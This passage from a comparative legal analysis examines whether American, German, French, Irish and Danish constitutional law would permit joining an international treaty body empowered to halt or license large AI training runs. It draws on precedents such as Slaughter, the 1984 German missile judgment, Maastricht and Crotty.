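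*Slaughter* also means that Congress probably can no longer have a halt enforced in the United States by a regulator whom a new president could not replace at will. Other governments might prefer such a regulator because the treaty would survive an election more easily. A commerce secretary, or a commission set up to apply compute limits, would serve at the president's pleasure. A president who wanted training to resume could dismiss officials until one agreed to loosen enforcement, although the statute would still bind their replacements.

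The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could use weaker tools, such as requiring a quorum or a supermajority before a commission acts, so that a decision needs support from members of both parties. For a halt, such a rule would have to apply to raising the limit but not to lowering it in an emergency. It also would not stop a president from dismissing members because of how they voted.

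Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result in *Slaughter* but worried that the president now also controls the large powers to make rules and decide cases that Congress gave independent agencies. According to *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026), Gorsuch wants the Court to go further and return legislative powers to Congress and judicial powers to the courts. If a majority followed him, a halt statute that left much to an American secretary's discretion would become harder to defend, even though the president could dismiss the secretary at any time.

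### Judicial power and the trade panels

Article III raises a separate problem when an international body decides disputes. The main American experience comes from trade. The US government can charge extra duties on foreign goods that it finds are subsidized or sold at unfairly low prices. Companies can ordinarily challenge these decisions in the Court of International Trade. Starting in 1989, the US-Canada free trade agreement let them ask for a binational panel instead. The panel has five members, most of them lawyers, whom the two governments choose mainly from agreed lists. It reviews the US agency's decision under American law and can send it back, and its ruling binds the agency. NAFTA extended the system to Mexico in 1994, and the United States-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA), which replaced NAFTA in 2020, kept it.

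Critics said this took judicial power away from judges. A panel with a Canadian majority could make the final decision on what an American statute required of an American agency. Its members did not have life tenure and had not been appointed as officers.

Defenders had two good answers. Under the public rights doctrine, Congress may keep some disputes between the government and private persons out of the ordinary courts, and customs duties are among the oldest examples. Panel members also serve in one case at a time, like the merchant in *Auffmordt*, who helped settle a customs dispute and whose decision was final. In its 1996 opinion, the Justice Department cited a similar case from 1985, in which the Supreme Court upheld a law that sent companies in a federal regulatory scheme to binding arbitration before private individuals, with only limited court review. The Court showed no concern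 about how the arbitrators were appointed.

The panels have lasted for more than thirty-five years, partly because no court has decided whether they are constitutional. The D.C. Circuit dismissed a challenge in 1997 because the group that brought it lacked standing. American lumber producers had a better case in 2005, after a panel's rulings had undermined duties on Canadian softwood. The two governments then settled the dispute, and in December 2006 the court dismissed the case without deciding the constitutional question.

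A halt body could not count on similar luck. If an inspector refused a training run, the developer would have an obvious and expensive injury, and no reason to wait for two governments to settle. The public rights argument would also be weaker, because companies have so far run computations on their own machines without asking permission, whereas nobody has ever had a right to import goods free of duty. Congress can certainly require a licence, and an agency can decide who gets one. But in *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the SEC must go before a jury in federal court to seek civil penalties for fraud. Fines for an illegal training run should go to the same kind of court, where the halt body's finding that a run broke the treaty should count as evidence at most.

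Congress planned for the possibility that a court would strike down the panels' binding effect. In that case, the implementing statute allows the president to accept a panel's decision, and the agency must then follow it. In 1988 President Reagan signed an order accepting all such decisions in advance. The statutory fallback is an excellent model for a halt, because the president, rather than an international body, would take the step most open to constitutional objection, which is making the decision binding. Reagan's order is a poorer model, because a president who accepts every decision in advance has not really considered any of them, and a court could well reach the same conclusion.

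### Which powers in the MIRI draft are exposed

The table assumes that Congress has made each of the body's decisions binding on American developers without any further American decision. It covers only objections about who holds the power.

| Power | Exposure | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ban above 10^24 FLOP | Low | Congress enacts it and American officials enforce it |
| Monitoring of data centres | Low | Inspectors gather information, and American officials can control entry |
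| Council votes on amendments | Low | Members act for their own governments, though the American member needs a proper appointment |
| Lasting change to a threshold | High | Officials whom the president cannot dismiss make a binding rule |
| Emergency change to a threshold | Very high | One such official makes the rule alone |
| Approval of a run above 10^22 FLOP | Very high | A Chinese official can refuse permission to an American company |
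| Order to pause a run | High | The technical body decides a case against a private party |
| Restart of an unlawful run | Moderate | Congress has already banned the run, but granting exceptions is executive work |
| Finding that a state broke the treaty | Low | It binds the government, which must use its own courts to take a company's hardware |

Most of these powers would be less open to constitutional challenge if the commerce secretary made the final decision, as in the sample clauses for a halt statute. The decision binding the developer would then come from an officer whom the president appointed and can dismiss. The secretary could also make the final decision on pause orders.

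The approval of mid-sized runs is much harder to fix, because its whole purpose is to give China a say over what happens in an American data centre. Congress could make the secretary's licence the only legal requirement and tell the secretary to consider whether both inspectors have signed. The secretary would normally refuse a licence if the Chinese inspector objected, but would have to be free to grant it anyway. A court would have little reason to object, since an American officer would have made the choice. But China would then be relying on a promise from the US government, whereas the draft seems to offer it a veto.

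## Germany: transfers of sovereign power and the core that cannot be transferred

Germany's constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, expressly allows the federation to transfer sovereign powers to international organisations, which the US Constitution never mentions. German lawyers therefore argue mainly about how parliament must consent and how much power it may transfer. Two chambers vote on federal statutes: the Bundestag, the elected parliament, with 630 seats, and the Bundesrat, where the sixteen state governments hold 69 votes. Germany's constitutional court, in Karlsruhe, can strike down a statute that approves a treaty.

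### Which article a halt treaty would use

Article 59(2) of the Basic Law requires a federal statute for any treaty that regulates Germany's political relations or concerns matters of federal legislation, and a treaty on halting AI training does both. Article 24(1) lets parliament transfer sovereign powers to an international organisation by statute. Such a transfer normally means letting the organisation exercise public authority inside Germany. Article 24(2) lets Germany join a system of mutual collective security and accept limits on its sovereignty to keep the peace. Article 23 has governed Germany's participation in the European Union since 1992.

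Article 79(3) forbids any constitutional amendment that affects human dignity, the principles of democracy and the rule of law, or the basic federal structure. The court calls this core Germany's constitutional identity, and parliament cannot transfer it by treaty either.

| Article | What it covers | Votes needed in the Bundestag | Votes needed in the Bundesrat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 59(2) | Ordinary treaties | Majority of votes cast: 316 if all 630 members vote | 35 of 69 if the subject requires its consent; otherwise it can only object |
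| 24(1) | Transfers to international organisations | As for 59(2) | As for 59(2) |
| 24(2) | Collective security | As for 59(2) | As for 59(2) |
| 23 | EU treaties that change the Basic Law in substance | Two thirds of members: 420 | Two thirds: 46 |
| 79(3) | The protected core | No majority is enough | No majority is enough |

The MIRI draft would need legislation under Article 59(2) for the treaty as a whole and under Article 24(1) for the powers to change limits, pause runs and approve restarts. One statute could serve both purposes. This is an easy route for what the court has described as a constitutional amendment in substance, because Article 24(1) does not require the 420 Bundestag votes that an ordinary amendment needs.

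The government would probably cite Article 24(2) as well, because the court gives governments considerable freedom to develop security alliances. In 1994 it accepted NATO as a system of mutual collective security. But NATO's members promise to help one another against an attack, whereas the parties to a treaty halting AI training would mainly promise to restrain themselves. A court might accept that such a treaty keeps the peace, but relying on Article 24(2) alone would be risky.

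### The missile judgment of 1984

In December 1979 NATO's members decided to station new American medium-range nuclear missiles in Western Europe while seeking talks with the Soviet Union on limiting such weapons. West Germany was to receive cruise missiles and 108 Pershing II missiles. The US president would decide whether to authorise their use, and West Germany had no veto. The president had to consult the allies, with particular regard for the country the missiles would be launched from, but could skip the consultation if there was a surprise attack.

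The German government gave its final consent in November 1983. The Bundestag voted to support the decision but did not pass a statute. The Greens, who had entered parliament that year, sued, arguing that the government needed a statute to give that consent. The court had to decide whether Germany could let someone else choose to fire nuclear weapons from its soil, and what form its consent had to take.

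In the Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the Second Senate of 18 December 1984* (1984), seven of the eight justices rejected the application. They held that Article 59(2) covers only treaties, and that the government had made a unilateral declaration under treaties already in force. They reasoned that requiring a statute for every important act of foreign policy would take decisions away from the executive, which has its own democratic legitimacy. If the Bundestag disapproved, it could refuse funding or elect a new chancellor.

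The justices ruled that Germany had transferred sovereign powers, because it could no longer decide alone whether these weapons would be used from its territory. The government had argued that there was no such transfer. A transfer under Article 24(1) can be revocable, and it need not give the organisation direct power over individuals. The article allows transfers only to international organisations, not to states such as the United States, so the justices treated the US president, when authorising the missiles' use, as a special organ of NATO.

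The justices also held that Article 24(1) did not require a German veto, "at least for this very politically sensitive area". They considered consultation enough because America's nuclear arsenal gave it a special role in the alliance and Germany had promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty not to control nuclear weapons. They left open whether Germany could make a transfer that excluded all German influence, or one that put it at a disadvantage compared with similar states.

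The statutory basis came from two 1955 laws that approved Germany's entry into NATO and the presence of allied forces, but neither mentioned these missiles. In 1981, in a case about the air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, the court had held that later steps under a treaty need no new statute if the treaty describes the planned development specifically enough, though fundamental changes do. In the missile case, the court found the NATO treaty specific enough because strategy and weapons technology change quickly, and detailed rules would soon have become obsolete.

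The Greens also argued that the Pershing II, which they said could reach Moscow in about 12 to 14 minutes, made a pre-emptive Soviet strike or an accidental war more likely. The justices left assessing this risk to the government and said they would intervene only if its assessment was manifestly arbitrary.

Justice Mahrenholz dissented. He thought the majority had read the 1955 laws as permitting weapons that nobody could then have imagined, on a scale the United States would decide. The Eurocontrol case, by contrast, had concerned a narrow technical power to collect fees. Mahrenholz objected to relaxing a formal safeguard just because it was inconvenient internationally, and he rejected the need for speed as an excuse because new weapons take years to develop. He also argued that replacing the chancellor would not undo Germany's consent, which would remain valid under international law.

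### How close a halt comes to the missiles

The judgment is the best German precedent for a body that could halt AI training. It allowed a foreign president to decide whether to fire nuclear missiles from Germany, so it is hard to argue that an outsider may never decide how much computation a German company uses. The majority's reason for accepting open wording also applies to training limits, which go out of date as algorithms improve. The court left it to the government to assess the risk of nuclear war, and would probably not second-guess the government's view of the risk from superintelligence either.

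A power to change one number may meet even Mahrenholz's stricter standard, because it is more like the Eurocontrol fees than a general mandate for defence. The amendment clause in the MIRI draft does not meet it, because the Executive Council could use the clause to rewrite almost anything.

But the parallel is weaker in other respects. NATO defends Germany, and Germany sits on its council. China is not an ally, and Germany's right under the draft to recommend amendments is much weaker than a right to be consulted. The 1984 case also did not test individual rights, because the procedure the Greens used protects only the powers of parliament. Once Germany carried out a halt, it would restrict companies directly, and they would certainly invoke their rights.

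The American and Chinese inspectors who approve mid-sized runs raise a more technical problem, because Article 24(1) does not directly cover transfers to foreign states. To uphold their authority under that article, a German court would have to treat a Chinese inspector in Bavaria as an organ of the treaty organisation, which would be hard to justify unless the treaty expressly says so.

### Rights and a place to appeal

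The court first limited transfers to protect fundamental rights. A German grain exporter had lost a deposit under European Community rules and complained that this violated its rights. In 1974 the court held, by five votes to three, that it would review Community law against German fundamental rights as long as the Community had no comparable catalogue of rights. Lawyers call this decision *Solange I*, after the German for "as long as". In *Solange II* (1986), the court held that it would no longer carry out such reviews as long as the Community, and especially its Court of Justice, generally protected rights to a substantially equal standard.

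A new halt body would be closer to the Community of 1974, because it would have no catalogue of rights and no court. Developers could invoke their property rights and their freedom to carry on a business, and universities their freedom of research. The government would have a strong answer on the merits, since the Basic Law also obliges the state to protect life, but would find it harder to explain where a developer could challenge a mistaken decision.

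In a 2022 case, companies that had lost patents complained to Germany's Federal Constitutional Court that the European Patent Office's internal appeal boards were not independent. The court dismissed the complaints as inadmissible, but its *Constitutional complaints challenging the European Patent Office’s system of appeal inadmissible* (2023) lists minimum requirements for any international organisation that receives powers under Article 24(1). People affected by the organisation's acts need an independent body with enough authority to review them, a fair hearing, a free choice of lawyer and an effective remedy. Acts that fall below the minimum do not apply in Germany, and the government and parliament have a continuing duty to see that the organisation meets it.

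Until 2016, the head of the European Patent Office's appeal boards was also a vice-president of the office and took instructions from its president, who could propose disciplinary action against board members. The Federal Constitutional Court saw arguments that this arrangement had fallen short, but it found a 2016 reform sufficient. The reform put the boards in a separate unit whose head answers only to the member states' council. Kluwer Patent Blog's *German Federal Constitutional Court dismisses appeals against the EPO's system of appeals* (2023) concludes that Germany, having joined, is stuck with the system. That seems too pessimistic, because the reform came while some of the complaints were pending.

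Neither the Executive Council nor the technical body in the MIRI draft would qualify as an independent appeal body. This matters less if a German agency issues each order, because the developer could then sue in a German court. But that court could annul the order, which would put Germany in breach of the treaty. An American developer would probably have to sue through a German or other EU subsidiary, because the Federal Constitutional Court does not let companies from outside the EU invoke most of the Basic Law's rights.

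### Powers defined in advance

In its 1993 judgment on the Maastricht Treaty, which created the European Union, the court shifted its focus from rights to democracy. It reasoned that the right to vote for the Bundestag would be meaningless if the Bundestag gave away most of its power to decide. Voters can therefore challenge a transfer in court. The Bundestag must keep functions of substantial weight, and a treaty must define the transferred powers precisely enough for parliament to know what it is approving. Acts of European institutions that go beyond those powers do not bind Germany.

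The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009) applied these ideas to the Treaty of Lisbon, which lets EU governments change some treaty rules without a new ratification. The court accepted the treaty but rejected the German statute that accompanied it, because the statute gave the Bundestag and Bundesrat too little say over such changes. Germany could not complete its ratification until parliament had passed a replacement statute, which took less than three months. Under the new statute, Germany's representative must vote against certain changes unless parliament has approved them first.

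That solution depends on Germany having a vote, because it works through parliament's instructions to the German delegate. Parliament would have no one to instruct on a council that had American and Chinese members but no German seat.

The Lisbon judgment also confirmed two kinds of review that the court still uses. In identity review, the court checks whether a measure affects the core that Article 79(3) protects. In ultra vires review, it checks whether an institution has exceeded the powers it received. The excess must be manifest and must shift power significantly away from the member states, so an ordinary legal mistake is not enough.

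The court first found such an excess by an EU institution in May 2020. The European Central Bank had bought more than two trillion euros of government bonds, and the EU's Court of Justice had upheld the programme. The German court held, by seven votes to one, that the bank had not shown it had weighed the programme's wider economic effects, and that the Court of Justice had reviewed this so superficially that its judgment was itself ultra vires. It ordered Germany's central bank to stop taking part after three months unless the European Central Bank supplied the missing reasons. The European Central Bank did so, and the purchases continued. The News' *Brussels sees threat to EU law in shock German ruling* reports that the European Commission responded by reaffirming the primacy of EU law.

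A halt body's decisions would face the same kind of review. Suppose the technical body lowered the training limit to 10^20 FLOP, which a single H100 chip reaches in about a day. Student projects would become illegal, and a German court could reasonably find that the new limit had little to do with preventing superintelligence. The court would find it much harder to review a refusal to lift the halt, because the draft contains no test for when training must resume. The lack of a test could also count against the treaty when it first comes before the court, since parliament would be approving a power without knowing what would end it.

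### The missing two-thirds vote

The 2013 agreement on a Unified Patent Court gave a new international court power over patent disputes between private parties. The Bundestag approved it unanimously in 2017, but Wolters Kluwer's *Federal Constitutional Court voids the German UPCA Ratification Law* (2020) reports that only about 35 to 38 members were present. A patent lawyer challenged the approval, and the Federal Constitutional Court declared it void in February 2020 by five votes to three.

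The Federal Constitutional Court's *Act of Approval to the Agreement on a Unified Patent Court* (2020) explains that transferring sovereign power to the patent court changed the Basic Law in substance, so approval needed a two-thirds majority. The court also held that citizens can insist on the correct procedure. Article 23 applied even though the patent court was not an EU institution, because the agreement was closely tied to EU law. Both chambers voted again at the end of 2020, and the Constitutional Court rejected two applications to stop the second approval law in 2021 (Kluwer Patent blogger (2021), in *German FCC*). The patent court opened in 2023, ten years after governments signed the agreement.

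A worldwide halt treaty would not normally fall under Article 23. It might if the EU joined alongside its member states, or if the treaty was written to supplement the EU's AI Act, which uses a threshold of 10^25 FLOP to identify models that need stricter oversight. A cautious government would secure 420 votes in the Bundestag whichever article it relied on.

### A committee without a German seat

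The closest case to a halt body on which Germany has no vote concerns CETA, the trade agreement between the EU and Canada. Its Joint Committee of EU and Canadian representatives can amend the protocols and annexes, which make up most of the agreement's text, and its decisions bind both sides. The committee acts by consent, so Canada cannot impose anything on the EU. But the EU's governments usually settle their common position by qualified majority, so they can outvote Germany.

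The Federal Constitutional Court (2022) doubted that such decisions would have the democratic legitimacy the Basic Law requires. If no German representative takes part, German voters have nobody to hold responsible. The wording also left unclear whether the parties had to approve the committee's amendments.

The court did not have to resolve these doubts, because the German government had dealt with them more than five years earlier. In a preliminary ruling on 13 October 2016, the court had set the conditions under which Germany could let parts of CETA apply before ratification. By 28 October the EU's members had declared that they would adopt any position on matters within national powers by common accord, which gave Germany a veto, and that the European Commission would propose no amendments or binding interpretations in the meantime. Germany and Austria also declared that they could end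 the provisional application themselves.

These safeguards covered only the provisional stage. After Germany approved the full agreement, three campaign groups brought a new complaint against the committees and the investment tribunals, according to Agence Europe's *Three German NGOs lodge a constitutional appeal against ratification of CETA*.

### Has the court become more lenient?

Recent decisions suggest that the court is less inclined to confront international institutions. In 2024 it dismissed a challenge to a minimum vote share for parties in European Parliament elections, which Knecht's *Breaking with Lisbon* treats as a departure from the court's 2009 approach. In autumn 2025 it decided the case of Vera Egenberger, whom a Protestant welfare organisation had turned down for a job that required church membership. The Court of Justice had ruled that national courts must be able to review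 such requirements. The employer argued that this ruling was ultra vires, but the constitutional court accepted it, while also finding that the German labour court had given too little weight to the church's autonomy.

In February 2026 the court refused to hear a complaint against two German permits for arms exports to Israel, brought by a Palestinian man in Gaza who had lost several relatives in Israeli attacks. In *Hauptsache bündnisfähig*, González Hauck (2026) argues that the court has made Germany's ability to act in alliances a central constitutional value, and criticizes this. A government could use that value to defend a security treaty on AI, though less easily if the main partner were China.

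Critics of ultra vires review object that one country's court should not have the final say on rules that many countries share. If every national court could reject a decision, the rules would soon differ between countries, and governments wanting to escape their obligations would have a respectable excuse. In *Kurswechsel im Europaverfassungsrecht* (Verfassungsblog, 2025), law professor Heiko Sauer welcomes the Egenberger decision as a change of course towards EU law and sees a healthy "deflation" of ultra vires review.

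Benedikt Riedl, who works for a former justice of the court, answers Sauer in Verfassungsblog's *No Elegy for Ultra Vires* (2026). Riedl argues that the EU has only the powers national parliaments gave it, so an institution that takes more breaks the link with voters. The Danish supreme court has also refused to follow the Court of Justice, and French, Italian and Czech courts reserve limits on EU authority. Riedl accepts that captured courts in Poland and Hungary have abused such arguments. He proposes a fixed procedure in which a national court must distinguish a simple error from a seizure of power, put its doubts to the Court of Justice first, and reject the answer only if the reasoning is indefensible.

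Riedl has the stronger argument on principle, but his remedy would not work for the MIRI draft. A German court that doubted a new training limit would have no international court to consult, so it would have to either defer to the body or overrule it. The lack of another court to check the body would also give German judges more reason to keep their own power to review its decisions.

### A halt body on which Germany has no vote

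Germany would have less influence under the MIRI draft than it had under CETA, where it could vote on the EU's position. In 1984 the court did not say whether a transfer may exclude German influence entirely. The CETA order suggests that a transfer cannot do so, at least where the body can change the treaty. That order relies on the protected core of democracy, which applies to Article 24 as well as Article 23. In the patent office case, the court also applied other standards from its EU cases to Article 24 bodies. The result probably depends on which power the body uses.

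Continuing the halt should be constitutionally safe, because the Bundestag would already have approved an indefinite ban and a refusal to lift it would create no new duty. Germany could also leave the treaty on twelve months' notice, and the Federal Constitutional Court treated a similar right, to end CETA's provisional application, as a last safeguard.

It is less certain that the court would accept a lower limit. It would probably accept a change within a range that the Bundestag had approved, even without a German veto, because parliament would have known the worst case, but the draft sets no range. The Director-General's emergency power may be easier to defend than a lasting change, since it lapses after 30 days and the court accepted in the missile judgment that a surprise attack might leave no time for consultation.

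The amendment clause would probably fail constitutional review. It lets two foreign governments change the treaty without ratification in Germany, and Germany has no vote that the Bundestag could control. This departs further from the Lisbon judgment than anything in CETA does.

The version published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* avoids this problem by letting any party block an amendment. It raises a different problem because France and the United Kingdom would have permanent seats on the council, while Germany would have to be elected. In 1984 the Constitutional Court left open whether Germany may accept worse treatment than similar states. But Germany has accepted the same arrangement in the UN Security Council, so this objection is unlikely to succeed on its own.

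Suppose a company in Bavaria wants to train a model with 5 × 10^22 FLOP, which would take sixteen H100 chips about five weeks. The American inspector agrees and the Chinese inspector refuses. Under the MIRI draft, the German government cannot overrule the refusal, and the company cannot appeal to an independent body. If the refusal took effect directly in German law, a German court could well find that it fell below the minimum standard from the patent office case and did not apply. Unless a German statute separately prohibited the run, the company could then train its model, and Germany would have broken its promise to the other parties.

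A challenge would probably come before Germany ratified the treaty, because any voter can bring one. The CETA conditions took fifteen days to meet, but the Unified Patent Court case lasted almost three years, and the Federal Constitutional Court asked the federal president not to sign the law in the meantime, which he agreed to.

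## France, Ireland, Denmark and Norway: amendments, referendums and special majorities

Germany lets parliament approve most transfers of power by ordinary statute and relies on its constitutional court to limit them. France, Ireland, Denmark and Norway rely more on the approval procedure itself. Each has an easy procedure for ordinary treaties and a harder one for treaties that transfer too much power, so a government that wants to join a body that could halt AI training must first work out which procedure applies.

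In France and Ireland, the main issue is whether the state loses control over an important decision, so being outvoted can be enough to trigger stricter requirements. In Denmark and Norway, it is whether the body's decisions bind people and companies inside the country without a further national decision. On the four-grade scale, the stricter requirements tend to begin at grade 3 in France and Ireland and at grade 4 in Denmark and Norway.

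The table gives the votes each route needs if every member votes.

| State | Ordinary route | Harder route |
|---|---|---|
| France | 289 of 577 in the National Assembly, which can override the Senate | Both houses pass the same amendment, then 555 of their 925 members approve it in a joint session, or voters do in a referendum |
| Ireland | 88 of 174 in the Dáil, the lower house | A bill to amend the constitution, then a majority in a referendum |
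| Denmark | 90 of 179 | 150 of 179, or 90 of 179 and a referendum |
| Norway | 85 of 169 | 127 of 169 |

### France: review before ratification

Under Article 54 of the French constitution, the president, the prime minister, the head of either house, or 60 members of either house can ask the Constitutional Council to review a treaty before France ratifies it. If the Council finds a clause incompatible with the constitution, parliament cannot authorise ratification until France has amended the constitution. Reviewing the treaty first also helps other governments, because they learn whether France can join before they rely on its promise.

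President François Mitterrand referred the Maastricht Treaty to the Constitutional Council in March 1992. The Council's *Decision no. 92-308 DC of 9 April 1992* (1992) allows France to join a permanent international organisation with decision-making powers if the other members accept the same transfers of power. But France must first amend its constitution if a treaty clause conflicts with it or jeopardises "the essential conditions for the exercise of national sovereignty".

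Two parts of the treaty failed the sovereignty test. Monetary union would give monetary policy to an independent central bank, and the Council considered control of money vital to national sovereignty. The Council accepted common visa rules for as long as European governments decided unanimously which countries' citizens needed a visa. From 1996 a qualified majority could decide, and the Council found that this change by itself required a constitutional amendment.

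The Council did accept one exception to unanimity on visas. If an emergency abroad threatened a sudden inflow of people, a qualified majority could require visas for up to six months. The Council allowed this because the measure was urgent and temporary.

Majority voting requires an amendment only if the subject is at the core of national sovereignty. The Maastricht Treaty also introduced it for consumer protection, and the Council did not object. The Council decides case by case which subjects are at that core, so a government cannot be sure in advance whether it will need an amendment.

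Later decisions added other triggers for a constitutional amendment. The Treaty of Amsterdam let European governments agree unanimously, after five years, to start deciding asylum and immigration rules by majority. In December 1997 the Constitutional Council required an amendment because France's parliament would not vote again before that step, although its government could veto it.

The Constitutional Council's decision of 22 January 1999 on the International Criminal Court required another constitutional amendment, which Pellet, in *A French Constitutional Perspective on Treaty Implementation*, places after those for Maastricht and Amsterdam. Two of the Council's objections concerned presidential and parliamentary immunity and French amnesty laws. The third, which is the most relevant to a body that could halt AI training, was that the court's prosecutor could question witnesses and inspect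 public places in France without French officials present, even when French courts were able to act themselves. The Council held that this too affected the essential conditions of sovereignty.

A treaty that a state cannot leave may also require a constitutional amendment. In October 2005 the Council reviewed two treaties abolishing the death penalty. One had a withdrawal procedure, and the Council found it compatible with the constitution. The other, a protocol to the UN covenant on civil and political rights, had none, and the Council held that France could not bind itself irrevocably without amending the constitution.

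In July 2017, France's Constitutional Council found that France could ratify CETA, the EU-Canada trade agreement, without amending its constitution. The Council checked the parts within the EU's exclusive powers only for conflict with France's constitutional identity and applied its full test to the rest. CETA's investment tribunals can order a state to pay compensation, but they cannot annul its laws. A body that could stop a training run would have a much stronger remedy. Despite the Council's ruling, France did not ratify CETA, because the French Senate voted against it in March 2024.

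#### A halt body before the Constitutional Council

The treaty published with *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* would probably require an amendment to the French constitution. France would have a permanent seat on the treaty's council, but a simple majority could change the training limit over its objection. The Constitutional Council would have to decide whether AI training is more like visas or more like consumer protection. The training limit seems closer to the core of sovereignty than a list of countries whose citizens need visas, because it would cover models for the French armed forces and intelligence services, and the treaty's council could lower it far enough to stop an entire industry. A government could still argue that a compute limit is a technical standard.

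The MIRI draft would be harder still to reconcile with the constitution as it stands, because France would have no vote on the limit. The clause that lets the Executive Council rewrite the treaty goes further than the one in the Treaty of Amsterdam, which gave France a veto. American and Chinese inspectors could also refuse a training run at a French data centre, whereas the criminal court's prosecutor could only gather evidence. Having French officials present would answer part of that objection, but the inspectors would still make the decision.

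Two features of the draft would help. Parties can leave on twelve months' notice, so France would not bind itself irrevocably. The Director-General's emergency changes also lapse after 30 days, whereas emergency visa requirements could last six months. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the emergency visa rule was an exception to a policy that France could otherwise veto.

France can solve all of these problems with a short amendment. For the International Criminal Court, it added one sentence saying that the Republic may recognise the court's jurisdiction under the treaty signed in July 1998. After the 1992 amendment, opponents of the Maastricht Treaty asked for a second review. The Constitutional Council's *Decision no. 92-312 DC of 2 September 1992* (1992) upheld the treaty and confirmed that amendments may make exceptions to existing constitutional rules. The main thing they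 may not change is the republican form of government, so France's protected core is narrower than Germany's.

Voters then approved ratification in a referendum on 20 September 1992, by 51 percent to 49. A group of deputies challenged the resulting law, but the Conseil constitutionnel, in *Décision numéro 92-313 DC* (1992), declined to review a law that the people had adopted directly. A French government that expected lawsuits over a halt might therefore prefer a referendum if it thought it could win.

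### Ireland: the voters decide

Ireland can amend its constitution only by referendum. A simple majority of those voting is enough, whatever the turnout. Three cases brought by individual citizens have largely settled when a treaty requires an amendment.

Raymond Crotty sued in 1986 to stop Ireland ratifying the Single European Act, which reformed the European Community. In April 1987 the Supreme Court accepted most of the treaty, including its expansion of majority voting. The court held that voters, in authorising membership in 1972, had also authorised changes that did not alter the Community's essential scope or objectives.

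Title III of the treaty, by contrast, committed the member states to consult one another and to try to form a common foreign policy. Nobody could outvote Ireland under it, and it created no law for Irish courts to apply. The judges still held, by three votes to two, that the government could not ratify it without a constitutional amendment. The constitution gives the government the power to conduct foreign policy, and the majority thought the government could not give up by treaty its freedom to decide that policy.

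*Crotty* is the strictest of the precedents in these four states because it applied to such a weak promise. Taken literally, it could cover many treaties that require a state to take others' views into account. *Pringle* (2012) narrowed the rule. Thomas Pringle, a member of the Dáil, challenged the treaty that created the European Stability Mechanism, a fund that lends to euro states in financial trouble. Ireland had to commit up to about €11 billion, and the fund could take some urgent decisions by an 85 percent majority, which Ireland alone could not block. Six of the seven judges still let the government ratify. They saw the treaty as a policy that Ireland had chosen, with a defined purpose and a capped contribution, rather than a surrender of its power to make policy.

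The third case, *Costello* (2022), concerned judicial power. CETA lets Canadian investors bring claims against Ireland before special tribunals. Patrick Costello, a Green Party member of the Dáil, argued that Ireland could not accept this without a referendum. He lost in the High Court in September 2021 (*Patrick Costello v The Government of Ireland, Ireland and The Attorney General*) and won in the Supreme Court fourteen months later.

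Doyle explains in *Constitutional Identity, Legal Autonomy, and Sovereignty* that each of the seven judges wrote a judgment, and different majorities formed on different issues. According to Transnational Dispute Management's *Costello v The Government of Ireland* (2022), four judges held that the constitution prevented ratification of CETA "as Irish law now stands", and six held that a change to the Arbitration Act 2010 would remove the obstacle. Three judges therefore saw no obstacle under existing law, three thought amending the Act would be enough, and only Justice Charleton thought it would not.

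The majority was mainly concerned that the existing Act would have required Irish courts to enforce a tribunal's award almost automatically, even if it conflicted with basic principles of the constitution. Justice Hogan proposed letting the High Court refuse to enforce an award that would compromise Ireland's constitutional identity or its duties under EU law. Although this change was comparatively simple, the government took more than two years to publish the outline of a bill to amend the Act, which it did in 2025.

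Under *Pringle*, Ireland could probably accept a fixed ban on runs above 10^24 FLOP without a referendum, because the ban has a defined purpose and Ireland would know in advance what it was giving up. A power to change the limit by majority vote would be much harder to defend. The other members of the Stability Mechanism could outvote Ireland on how to use the fund, but they could not increase Ireland's contribution without its consent. The treaty in the book does not similarly cap how far the council can lower the limit. If the treaty also stopped the Irish government from deciding its own position on a major security question, *Crotty* would count against it too.

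A referendum would therefore probably be necessary for either draft, and a cautious attorney general would almost certainly recommend one. Ireland held a referendum in 2001 before it joined the International Criminal Court. The drafters could reduce the chance of needing a referendum by setting a floor that the council cannot go below without new Irish consent. If Irish courts had to enforce the body's pause orders, *Costello* would also require the implementing statute to let the High Court refuse an order that breaches the constitution.

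### Denmark: five sixths or a referendum

Section 20 of the Danish constitution lets parliament, the Folketing, delegate powers of Danish authorities to international bodies "set up by mutual agreement with other states". *From Maastricht to Edinburgh* describes two ways to approve such a bill. It passes if five sixths of all members vote for it, so 30 of the 179 members can block this route. If it wins only an ordinary majority and the government still wants it, it goes to a referendum.

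The referendum rule favours the government. Under section 42, voters reject a bill only if a majority of those voting oppose it and the opponents make up at least 30 percent of everyone entitled to vote. At 50 percent turnout, the opponents would need 60 percent of the votes. The 30 percent threshold made no difference for the Maastricht Treaty. The government could not get five sixths of the Folketing to support the treaty, and in June 1992 voters rejected it by 50.7 percent to 49.3. Turnout was about 83 percent, so the opponents made up roughly 42 percent of the electorate.

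Denmark's constitution has two procedures for joining international cooperation, and the role of parliament and the voters depends on how intense the cooperation is (Krunke 2014, *The Danish Lisbon Judgment*). Section 19 covers ordinary treaties, including those with bodies whose decisions bind Denmark only as a state. Section 20 applies when a body can exercise public authority directly over people and companies in Denmark.

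An international body's voting rule matters less in Denmark than in France. The Lisbon Treaty moved many subjects from unanimity to majority voting, and the Danish government approved it under section 19 without a referendum. A group of citizens argued that the government should have used section 20, but the Supreme Court rejected their claim in February 2013, accepting that the treaty did not delegate new powers of the kind section 20 covers. Once Denmark has delegated a power, other states can gain more influence over how it is used without a new referendum.

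#### Specified powers

Section 20 also allows the Folketing to delegate powers only to a specified extent, even by a five-sixths majority, and Danish courts can check whether a treaty meets that condition. Eleven citizens tested this limit in 1993 by suing the prime minister, Poul Nyrup Rasmussen, over the Maastricht Treaty. According to Statewatch's *Denmark*, the High Court rejected the case in 1994 because none of them could show a personal interest, but in August 1996 the Supreme Court ordered the High Court to hear it.

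The citizens lost on the substance in *Carlsen v. Rasmussen*, and CVCE's *Judgment by the Danish Supreme Court on accession to the Treaty* (1998) records that the judges were unanimous. They held that a statute must define the fields in which an international body may act and the kinds of power it may use. The statute can describe those fields broadly and leave room for interpretation. But the body may not decide the extent of its own powers, and the delegation may not go so far that Denmark is no longer an independent state.

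*Decision Concerning the Maastricht Treaty* notes that Danish courts may also review whether a Community decision stays within the Danish act of accession. Even if a delegation is lawful when Denmark joins, a later decision can therefore still be challenged.

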